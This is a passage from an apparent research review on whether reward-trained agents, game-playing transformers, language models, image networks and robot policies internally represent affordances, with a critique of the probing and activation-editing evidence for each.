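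That rise doesn't show much by itself. If each of three attempts had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, even if the agent knew nothing about traps. Comparing the success rates for safe pushes and trapping pushes would be more informative. The researchers suggest another explanation for the failures, which is that they edited only one square, so the rest of the activations still contradicted the new arrow.

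Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent tends to walk in circles until time runs out. This could mean that it represents a box as stuck, or only that it has no plan left to follow.

A more direct test would use only pushes the agent never makes, label each as impossible, safe or trapping, and train a probe to distinguish them. The probe would need to be compared with a strong baseline that takes the whole board as input, because the labels can always be worked out from the board alone.

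### Walls, dead ends and rejected routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network trained earlier by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues builds plans. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square in one layer, and classified 59 as path channels. In one of these, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without a probe.

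To check the classification, they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels directly also redirected the agent more often than the earlier probes had. The success rate was 86.3% for box channels, compared with 82.5% for the box probe, and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe.

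The network extends a plan by passing activation from one square to the next. If a box will move right from one square, the weights activate the "right" channel at the square it will reach. Other weights do the same in reverse, starting from the targets. The weights therefore contain the rule that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe this rule as part of a learned transition model, although training never required the network to predict the next board.

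The path channels become negative at walls, which stops the plan from running through them. The negative activation can also spread back along a route that has hit a wall, erasing its last few steps so that the plan can switch to another route. In one large level, the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the plan then ran through the wall. They repeated this edit in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned step had faded next to a negative square. The edit kept the step from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. This is the best evidence that the agent represents some moves as impossible and uses that information.

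There is also evidence that the network briefly represents moves that it then rejects. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the channels for both were active at first. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and within a step or two the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. Cutting the connections responsible for this inhibition kept both routes active. This differs from the 2024 study, which found no sign of simultaneous plans. But both routes led to a target, so the result doesn't show that the network represents pushes that would serve no purpose.

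A weak or negative activation can therefore occur because the push runs into a wall, because it leads to a dead end further on, or because the network favored a competing plan. The push is necessarily impossible only when it runs into a wall. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the path channels to action values, the estimates of future reward that DQN learns, but the match is loose. Each step reduces the reward, so activations should be weaker for longer routes, but they aren't. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first. When the researchers took a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and filled in both plans until each was two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer route.

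So the path channels combine what is possible, what is chosen and, to some extent, what is good. The weights seem to hold the network's general knowledge of pushing and apply it to a square when a growing plan reaches that square. If so, the activations may not contain a complete list of available pushes, even though the agent could in a sense work out any of them.

It is also unclear whether plans organize the representation. More than half of the channels carry path information, so it is plausible that the network represents boards with similar plans in similar ways. But the number of channels does not show how close the representations of two boards are, and these studies did not compare those distances.

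Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found similar path channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues could also decode the arrows from a DRC with one layer, a DRC with nine layers, and a ResNet, a common type of image network with no memory between moves. All of these networks process the board as a grid and keep separate activations for each square, which makes it natural to attach actions to places. The format may therefore come more from the architecture and the game than from reward. One could test this by training the same network to imitate a Sokoban expert and looking for the same arrows.

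### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network with a different architecture. It proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They studied the network without the search and found that in some positions it uses information about moves it would make later. The network could in principle play well without this information, by recognizing good patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

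*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far depends heavily on the position. It also found evidence that the network considers several alternative sequences of moves, similar to the two competing routes in Sokoban, which means that the network represents some moves it will not play. But a typical chess position allows about 30 moves, most of them not worth considering, so a network that represents a few promising sequences has already selected among its affordances.

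A network also does not always play the move that its look-ahead favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned priors about which moves are generally good can override its look-ahead. Allchin similarly found agents that encoded the hidden state of their task but made little use of it.

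## Do models that never act show the same structure?

The Sokoban agents learned from reward, and they represent the pushes they plan, some they reject and some that walls block. This is evidence for an effect of reward only if networks trained without reward lack such representations. The best-studied test uses another board game, in which a network learned to predict recorded moves but was not trained to win.

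### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can change discs on the far side of the board, working out which moves are legal requires tracking the colours everywhere.

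In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on written records of Othello games (summarized in Yuan and Søgaard, 2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*). Every playable square had its own word, a game was a sequence of these words, and the network learned to predict the next word. The network received no board, rules or reward. One version learned from about 140,000 real games and another from millions of synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random.

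The researchers then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even if no real game could have reached it. So the network had learned to reconstruct the board and used the result to predict legal moves, rather than just memorizing common sequences of moves.

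Linear probes did much worse, with errors on about a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the reason in 2023. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". While a black disc stays in place, this activation changes sign every turn, so over a game it has no consistent relation to the colour black. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by combining the activation with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When linear probes were trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, their error rate fell below 10%.

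This encoding suits the prediction of legal moves, because the rule is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". It also fits Gibson's point that an affordance depends on the animal as well as its surroundings, since a move to the same square can be legal for one player and illegal for the other. The network encodes the board relative to whichever player moves next, although it is neither player and was never rewarded for a move.

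### Grouping boards by their legal moves

The probes and edits show that the network encodes the board, but they don't show which boards it represents similarly. There is reason to expect it to group boards by their legal moves. When a program picks moves at random, the best prediction for a board with k legal moves gives each move a probability of 1/k. Two boards with different discs but the same legal moves therefore have the same best prediction, and a network that only had to predict the next move could represent them the same way.

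Vafa and colleagues tested this with their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on arbitrary labels for a few inputs and checks which other inputs get the same answer. They ran 100 rounds with 100 labelled examples each. The inputs came from 210 different ten-move openings that all led to the same board, so the network couldn't succeed just by noticing which moves the players had made. The networks had trained on 20 million games, and their top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time.

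They also used a simpler task, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. It can stay, step left or step right, but it can't step off either end, so the three middle positions allow the same moves. In both tasks, the researchers scored how well each network distinguished different states. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the network always gave the same answer. The table separates pairs of states that allow the same moves from pairs that don't. RNNs, LSTMs and the two versions of Mamba are alternatives to the transformer.

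| Network | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 | 0.764 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.920 |

Every network was worse at telling two states apart when both allowed the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues report that all ten differences are statistically significant. The networks therefore grouped states by available actions, though they never received a reward. This result is closer to what we are looking for than anything in the maze or Sokoban experiments, which measured chosen actions.

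The Othello transformer treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves, but less alike than identical boards. If the researchers' rescaling of the scores is linear, the model gave the same answer about 85% of the time to two move sequences that led to the same board, 77% of the time to different boards with the same legal moves, and 69% of the time to boards with different legal moves, where chance is 50%.

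Shared legal moves also explain little of the transformer's overall failure to tell boards apart. Its score for all pairs of different boards was 0.624, and leaving out the pairs with the same legal moves raises it only to 0.625. Such pairs must therefore be rare in the test, and the transformer confused many boards that allowed different moves.

States with the same legal moves also tend to be alike in other ways. On the line, two different positions that allow the same moves are 1.33 steps apart on average, and positions that allow different moves are 2.29 steps apart. A network that confused nearby positions would produce the same pattern in the table without representing legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than other boards. The split scores don't include untrained networks, which would show how much of the difference comes from this resemblance.

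There is some indirect evidence about the effect of training. The transformer scored 0.843 at telling different boards apart when fine-tuned from random weights, but 0.624 after learning to predict moves. Its consistency on identical boards hardly changed, from 0.708 to 0.703. So learning to predict moves made it merge more different boards without making it better at recognizing identical ones. The other four networks also merged more boards after training, but they became more consistent too.

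In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. When it got some discs wrong, the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They conclude that the network often recovers just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. One wrong disc might often leave the legal moves unchanged, so a comparison with random errors of the same size would make their conclusion more convincing.

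Through training to predict moves, the transformer had learned useful information about the whole board, even if it generalized partly by legal moves when it had few examples. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6% if it had first been trained to predict moves and 75.4% if it hadn't. For whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Neither answer can be worked out from the legal moves alone.

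### Do the networks agree on a board?

Yuan and Søgaard reach a more favourable conclusion about what such networks learn. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello game records. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were illegal.

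They tested whether different models learn the same representation, rather than training probes. They took two models' activations for the same games, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets after mapping. One version of the method learned the map from matched examples, and another learned it without them. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They also plotted a few positions in which the square with the most similar representation to the predicted move was adjacent to it on the board. They argue that this is stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided, and describe the models as up to 99% accurate at identifying positions on the board without supervision.

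However, the mapping compares the models with each other, not with a board, so they would still match well if they all grouped positions by legal moves. Neighbouring squares might also have similar representations because moves to them tend to become legal at similar times.

The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. At that stage they predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on synthetic games and 15% to 18% of the time on real ones. Models that make this many illegal predictions can't all represent the board accurately, so high similarity must be possible without accurate board representations. Something as simple as the number of moves played could contribute to the similarity.

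The better evidence that these networks encode the board is still that editing their representation of it changes their predictions as the rules of Othello require. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' results, because an Othello network might encode every disc while legal moves have an outsized influence on how it generalizes, much as the easy feature dominated the similarities in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

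### Looking past the next step

Two board positions that allow the same moves now usually allow different moves later. Representing them differently therefore helps a network predict whole games, and there is evidence that language models make this kind of distinction.

The evidence comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Suppose states 1 and 2 both emit F or Q with equal probability, but state 1 leads to a state that always emits F and state 2 to one that always emits Q. The next token has the same probabilities in both cases, but the one after it does not. The best possible predictor has to track its belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the current belief is the row of probabilities η, then after token x it becomes

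η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the machine emits x and moves from state i to state j.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines. They did not change the models' weights, so the models could learn the pattern only from the prompt. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear regression on the activations at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states, depending on the model and machine. When the researchers shuffled the belief states as a control, it explained almost none.

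The activations contained more than the next-token probabilities. In two of the four families of machines, they predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did. Results for a third family varied. In the fourth, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe could distinguish them. The high percentages slightly overstate the evidence, because in most families the activations also predicted these belief states surprisingly well on random sequences of independent letters.

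Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations for the last ten letters. The models' predictions shifted to what the new belief implied, and edits to the last third of the layers worked best. Substituting an unrelated belief did not produce this shift. Since the belief state determines the next-token probabilities, the edits might have worked only by changing those probabilities. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

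These machines involve no actions, so the experiment doesn't test affordances directly. But if the tokens recorded actions and their results, the belief state would include whatever can be inferred from them about which actions will work. A locked door and an unlocked one can look the same, and a model that tracked belief states would represent them differently after reading that someone had turned the key. Allchin's reward-trained agents often failed to learn hidden states of this kind, although the tasks and networks are too different for a fair comparison.

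### Language models that learn from plans

A more direct test of affordances uses language models that write plans. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, on two standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, an arm has to stack blocks in a given arrangement. The arm can pick up a block only if it is holding nothing and no other block is on top of that one. In Logistics, an airplane delivers packages between cities. The model learned to predict the text of a plan from a goal and a starting state. It learned by imitation, without reward, from plans in which every action was valid.

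To test whether the model could tell valid actions from invalid ones, the researchers stopped a plan at a random step and appended each possible next action in turn. They averaged the activations over the words of that action and trained a linear probe to predict whether it was valid. They scored the probe with F1 because often over 90% of the candidate actions were invalid. F1 was close to 1 from the middle layers on.

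A score this high requires the probe to correctly classify valid actions that the model wasn't going to choose. The Sokoban probes could not test this, because their labels did not separate impossible pushes from unplanned ones. Here, a probe can decode whether an action is possible separately from whether the model will choose it.

It is less clear that fine-tuning on plans caused the model to encode whether an action is valid, because Emami and colleagues report no probes on the original Gemma model. That model might already have separated valid from invalid actions, since the prompt lists the starting state, the rules are simple, and Blocksworld is a common textbook problem.

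The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed a proposed action. A model could check each proposal against the earlier text without keeping a list of the available actions. Two states with the same valid actions might then have quite different activations until someone proposes an action, so the probe doesn't show whether the model groups states by the actions they allow. The researchers didn't edit the activations, so they could not establish whether the model plans with the information that the probe detects.

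Probes for individual facts about the state gave uneven results. Whether the arm was empty was perfectly readable, but which block was on which was not. In Logistics, package locations had the lowest scores. The arm can lift one block off another only if the first is on top of the second, so judging that action correctly requires the fact that was hard to read. The uneven scores are therefore weak evidence that the model represents what it can do better than how things are.

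Emami and colleagues suggest that the scores may be uneven because some facts are rarely true. With five blocks, there are 20 possible statements of the form "block x is on block y", and at most four can be true at once. But valid actions were also rare, and the probe for them succeeded. The amount of data may also explain the uneven scores, since each fact seems to have had about one example per plan, while the validity probe had one for every candidate action. The comparison between actions and facts is therefore suggestive at best.

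### Random plans and optimal plans

The researchers also varied where the training plans came from. One set had optimal plans from a planning program. Another had random walks, in which a program took a few random valid actions and then set the final state as the goal. The third had random walks that never revisited a state. The sets had the same number of plans, and the models trained on each solved at least 97% of new problems of the same size.

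They then looked at the probabilities the models gave each candidate action. The table shows how often a model ranked every valid action above every invalid one.

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

The models that learned from optimal plans gave nearly all the probability to the action they chose. Among the other actions, valid ones got hardly more probability than invalid ones. This makes sense because an optimal plan never includes valid actions that lead away from the goal. The same explanation fits the middle row. A random walk that can't return to an earlier state never undoes its last action, so the training data leaves out some valid actions in situations where they are possible.

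Probes could read an action's validity from the activations in all three cases, even when the output probabilities did not reflect it. On harder problems, with six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on ordinary random walks reached none of the goals. Their output probabilities no longer separated valid from invalid actions, but the probes still did. So a model can encode information about affordances that its outputs don't reflect, at least when its training data contain only good choices.

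### What image models learn about places to move

Most networks that process photographs offer another comparison, because they learn to recognize or describe images and never to move through the places shown. In *Humans and CNNs see differently*, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. They asked 152 people about the possible actions in each scene, and about its objects, materials, category and overall properties such as openness. For each of these five descriptions, they measured how much every pair of scenes differed.

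The groupings by possible action were fairly distinct: their correlation with the other four averaged 0.30, compared with 0.61 among those four. This makes the photographs a good test, since a network that groups scenes by object or category won't automatically seem to group them by affordance.

The researchers then ran 90 of the scenes through three image networks trained to name the type of place, such as a kitchen or a forest. All five descriptions correlated with the similarities between the networks' activations. The correlation was highest for overall scene properties and much lower for possible actions than for the other four. Twelve people also viewed these scenes in a brain scanner. In the regions of their visual cortex that respond to scenes, possible actions had the highest correlation of the five.

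*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, the full study published in 2025, tested more networks. Those trained to recognize objects or scenes, or to do a range of other visual tasks, reflected affordances less well than they reflected objects. Training networks directly on labels for possible actions, or using affordance-focused descriptions from a language model, brought them closer to people's judgments, but no network matched those judgments completely.

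*Temporal misalignment in scene perception* measured electrical brain activity and found evidence that people process these affordances within 200 milliseconds, separately from objects and simple visual features. Image networks predicted the early brain responses well, but mostly because they captured the simple features. *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* asked people to draw the path they would take through each scene, and found only low correlations between these paths and network activations. However, people drew the path they would choose, so the comparison partly tests their choices and not just which paths they saw as possible.

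The neuroscientist Iris Groen, who led the research, argues in the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) that people connect what they see to their experience of a physical world, and that AI models can't because they exist only in a computer. The study doesn't test this explanation, because it didn't compare networks that had learned by acting with networks that hadn't. It did vary the training target, and training on affordance labels helped even without any experience of moving. The study also found that GPT-4 was worse than people at judging possible actions, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models may do better.

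### Handles, blades and verbs

Image networks do better at showing which part of an object a person can use. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of several large image networks to mark the region of an object that supports each of seven kinds of action. They trained the probes on 11,800 images and scored them on 14,020 others by how well the predicted regions overlapped with the correct ones.

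Networks that are good at three-dimensional shape did best, particularly the DINO family, which learns from unlabeled images. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did worse but improved considerably when the probe also received estimates of depth and surface angle. DINOv2 gained little from these estimates, which suggests that its activations already contained similar information.

DINO's activations separate objects into parts such as handles, blades and rims. A probe can then learn that handles are for grasping, even if the network represents only the part and not the action. The researchers compared the activations for a mug's handle with those for other ring-shaped things. When only the rings were visible, the network represented all of them as similar to the handle, whatever their material or colour. When the whole objects were visible, object identity overrode the shared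 shape, and the similarity disappeared for rings that weren't part of a cup. A network organized by affordance would presumably keep more of the similarity between rings that a hand can grip.

The same study found a closer link to actions in Flux, a network that generates images from text. Zhang and colleagues had it edit pictures following instructions such as adding a hand to hold a knife, and recorded which parts of the picture its activations for the verb drew on most. These were usually the places where a person would touch the object, even when Flux failed to draw the hand. Flux had no training on affordances, but the resulting maps came close to those from methods that learn from pictures of people using objects.

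Flux never acts, but its training images show many people holding things, with captions that describe what they are doing. Like records of Othello games, its data includes other agents' actions. The affordances a network can learn from such images and captions are those of human bodies, and mostly the ones people photograph and write about.

### The training target as an alternative to reward

Many of these results can be explained without referring to reward. A network tends to represent situations similarly when they require the same output. PPO's output in the maze was the agent's next move, and it grouped locations by best move. DQN's output was a set of action values, and it grouped locations with matching values. For a network that predicts random Othello moves, the ideal output is the set of legal moves, and the network is worse at distinguishing boards that have the same legal moves.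 Scene classifiers don't need to output anything about actions, and affordances only weakly influence their activations.

Emami and colleagues' three sets of plans come closest to an experiment on this. The model, the loss and the number of plans were the same for each set, and no model received a reward. Only the actions in the plans differed, and that was enough to determine whether the trained model favoured all valid actions or only its own choice. This result is about the models' outputs, though, where we would most expect the training target to matter.

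The training target can't explain everything these networks encode. The activations of models trained on optimal plans still separated valid from invalid actions, language models encoded more than the next token, and DINO represented handles without labels. These cases seem to require a broader explanation. For example, information about what is possible may help a network produce many different outputs. The target may have more influence on which situations a network groups together than on what a probe can find.

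If this is right, prediction could sometimes produce more grouping by available actions than reward does. Suppose an Othello player has ten legal moves. An agent rewarded for making any legal move needs to find only one of them. A network trained to predict random play has to represent all ten, because it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 10%, and its loss is infinite if a move it gave zero probability occurs.

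Most recorded behaviour, however, isn't random, because people and expert programs mostly choose actions that suit their goals. The results for optimal plans show how little a model's outputs then reflect the other possible actions. A network that predicts expert moves has almost the same target as an agent that has learned to play well, so the two might group situations similarly. This would also apply to most robot policies, which learn from demonstrations.

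Researchers could test this in Othello by training the same transformer on the same positions in three ways: to predict random legal moves, to predict an expert's moves, and to choose moves for reward. They could then compare pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs, some with identical legal moves and some without, using an untrained network as a baseline. If only the training target matters, the network that predicts random moves should group boards by legal moves most strongly, and the other two should resemble each other. If reward has a separate effect, the network trained on reward should differ from the one that predicts the expert's moves.

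## What do robot policies represent?

If the training target largely determines which situations a network treats as alike, robot policies trained by imitation should group situations by the demonstrator's movements. These policies output actions but mostly learn without reward, so they are better for testing how outputting actions affects a network's representations than for testing how reward does.

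### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. The policy receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. A command is typically seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it.

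There are two common ways to produce these numbers. OpenVLA, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bins as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Models such as π0 and π0.5 add a second network, the action expert, which starts from random noise and turns it into a short sequence of commands over several steps. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the action expert learns. Training mixes a demonstrated sequence a with noise ε,

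a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa,

and minimizes the average of

‖V(a_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖².

Here V is the expert's output, o is what the robot observes, and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated commands). The target depends only on the demonstration and the noise, so this training is imitation.

A game agent's output, such as "up" in a maze, is already a kind of move. A robot needs different motor commands to grasp a cup on its left and the same cup on its right, although both movements use the same affordance. Training on these commands encourages a network to encode where the cup is, but does little to encourage similar representations of the two situations.

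*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm. The study measured how much the commands sent to the arm reveal about the verb in the instruction, such as "push", "fold" or "sweep". Converting the commands into tokens designed only to reproduce the movement lost some of this information, and stronger compression generally lost more. The researchers also trained tokens to preserve the instruction's content as well as the movement. Policies using these tokens succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% for policies using the same kind of tokens trained only to reproduce the movement.

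### Probing OpenVLA

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenVLA encodes facts about objects and about the robot's own actions. The model had been fine-tuned on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In each task, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The object facts included whether the bowl was on the plate and whether a drawer was open. The action facts were whether the robot had grasped an object and which object it should move towards next.

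The researchers trained one linear probe for object facts and one for action facts at each of 33 layers. Accuracy was above 0.90 for both in most layers. The researchers had expected object facts to become readable in earlier layers than action facts, but they found no sign of this.

These accuracies are hard to interpret. The data came from 50 successful episodes, five per task. The robot always moved a black bowl to the plate, and only the two black bowls varied in starting position. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the labels easy to predict and could have hidden a difference between layers. They also did not balance the labels, and removed only those that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, so a probe could still score well on a rarely true label by always predicting false.

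The probing results include no baseline from guessing, shuffled labels or an untrained network. The closest comparison is the embedding layer, which comes before the language model's 32 processing blocks. Probes did significantly worse there, so later layers probably make these facts easier to read. But every successful episode follows the same order of reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, so a probe that detected only how far the episode had progressed would get many action labels right.

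The action labels also record what the robot has done or should do next, not what it could do. The robot may be able to grasp the second black bowl as easily as the first, but if the instruction concerns the first, both action labels for the second are "no". A probe trained to predict whether the second bowl is within reach would be a better test of whether OpenVLA encodes affordances.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used a stronger baseline to test whether OpenVLA encodes how the scene is about to change. They represented each camera image by its embedding eₜ, the list of numbers that enters the language model, averaged over the image. The probes had to predict the change

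eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes on the model's activations did better than probes on the current embedding in all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and probes trained on shuffled labels predicted nothing. The comparison slightly favours the activations, because it takes the best of several probes and some of these saw both the activations and the embedding. A comparison with an earlier version of OpenVLA gave hints that this predictive information grows with training.

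Molinari and colleagues describe OpenVLA as trained by policy-based reinforcement learning, counting imitation as a special case. But OpenVLA learned by imitation, so their result is not evidence about training on reward. The result also concerns only the changes that follow when a robot carries out its task. A network that encoded only its own next movement could predict much of what the camera will see. Representing affordances would also require encoding what would happen if the robot did something else.

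### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened on the activations of five vision-language-action models. They recorded a model's activations while it completed one task (task A). They then gave the model a different scene and an instruction for task B, and at every time step replaced some of its activations with those from the same step of task A. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions that represent upcoming commands.

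If the injected activations mean "pick up the cup", the robot should go to the cup wherever it is now. If they specify a path, the robot should repeat its movement from task A. To see which it did, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare each command with the commands from task A and from an ordinary run of task B. They left out steps where the two similarities differed by 0.05 or less. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps where the command was closer to the one from task A.

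| Model | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

X-VLA's override rate is less impressive than it looks, because 60% of its steps were near-ties. Injecting random activations of the same size into π0.5 gave an override rate of about 50%. GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA were therefore close to chance overall, although the injection still prevented them from completing task B. But GR00T N1.5's rate was 85.6% in one group of tasks and 33.3% in another, and SmolVLA's was 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language part.

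Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts exchange information layer by layer. The method may also have contributed, because the injection replaced a layer's full output in the other models, but in SmolVLA it replaced only what one component of the layer adds and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

A repeat of the experiment used π0.5 on a physical robot arm. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. With injected activations, the arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of the 49 runs without injection and in one of the 48 runs with random activations.

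They then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 cm from its original position. In all 50 runs, the arm grasped once and released at the recorded position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. Otherwise, the gripper closed on air.

A gripper controlled by a general sense of what is graspable would not close where there is nothing to grasp. Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert runs "coordinate-bound motor programs", or movements tied to positions in the workspace. As further support, they cite benchmark results from other researchers, which are important because they involve no injection. When the benchmark moved objects slightly, OpenVLA and π0 failed at every LIBERO task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

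### What replaying activations cannot show

The location of the injection seriously limits what the experiment can show. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers. If Grant and colleagues number them from zero, as they do for GR00T N1.5, then layers 16 and 17 are the last two, followed by little more than the step that converts activations into commands. Replacing these layers with a recording is therefore close to playing back the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position however the rest of the model represented the object. Injecting random activations shows that not just any disturbance produces task A, but it doesn't address this problem.

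Without injection, the same arm went to the object's new position. The policy must therefore use the object's current position, and it might also represent whether the arm can grasp the object, in layers that the injection bypassed. A more informative experiment would briefly inject activations into earlier layers and then let the policy react to the scene.

Grant and colleagues discuss other limits. They did not shift the whole simulated world, so the positions could be relative to the surroundings rather than the workspace. The injected activations were also unusual for the model. At layer 16, only 0.4% fell within the range that covers 95% of natural activations. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the result, because random activations were at least as unusual and did not produce task A. The physical test covered one model and one pair of tasks.

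Their experiments with instructions suggest where else to look for affordances. In one group of LIBERO tasks, all ten goals share a scene, so many actions are possible and only the instruction determines which one is right. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate in this group fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. In a group where the scene gives more of a clue to the task, it fell less, from 91.0% to 31.6%. In four of the five models, editing the vision-language part could restore the choice of goal without an instruction. So the vision-language part seems to select the goal, and the action expert, in models that have one, turns it into movement.

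A representation of what is possible would more plausibly be in the vision-language part, before the choice of goal. The shared scene could be used to test this, because changing the instruction changes which action the policy chooses but not which actions are possible. Jamming a drawer would make an action impossible even if the instruction never mentions the drawer.

### Teaching policies about affordances

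Three systems from 2026 with similar names add affordances to a policy's training. In these systems, "affordance" has a narrower meaning than Gibson's and refers mainly to the part of an object that the robot should touch to carry out its current instruction. For example, a mug's handle counts as an affordance when the instruction is to lift the mug, but not when it is to open a drawer.

- Afford-VLA, by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), marks the relevant region of the camera image. It averages the visual features of the 16 highest-scoring patches and passes the result to the network that outputs commands.
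- AffordVLA, by Kong, Su and colleagues (2026), uses a separate "teacher" during training. One model names the relevant part, such as "hammer handle", and another produces visual features that emphasize it. Training then makes the features in the policy's twelfth layer more similar to the teacher's. The robot doesn't need the teacher afterwards.
- AffordanceVLA, by Yu, You and colleagues (2026), adds a network to π0 that predicts what the target object looks like, where to touch it, and its shape and position in three dimensions. This network first trains on 8.8 million examples, mostly from sources other than robots.

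All three improved performance. Afford-VLA succeeded in 97.4% of LIBERO trials, compared with 95.4% for the same system without affordances. On five simulated two-armed tasks, AffordVLA succeeded in 61.2% of trials in simple scenes and 28.8% in cluttered ones. The best competing policies scored 46.4% and 10.2%, but they differed from AffordVLA in other ways too. In a closer comparison, AffordVLA reached a 45% success rate about 5,200 training steps sooner than the same model without the teacher.

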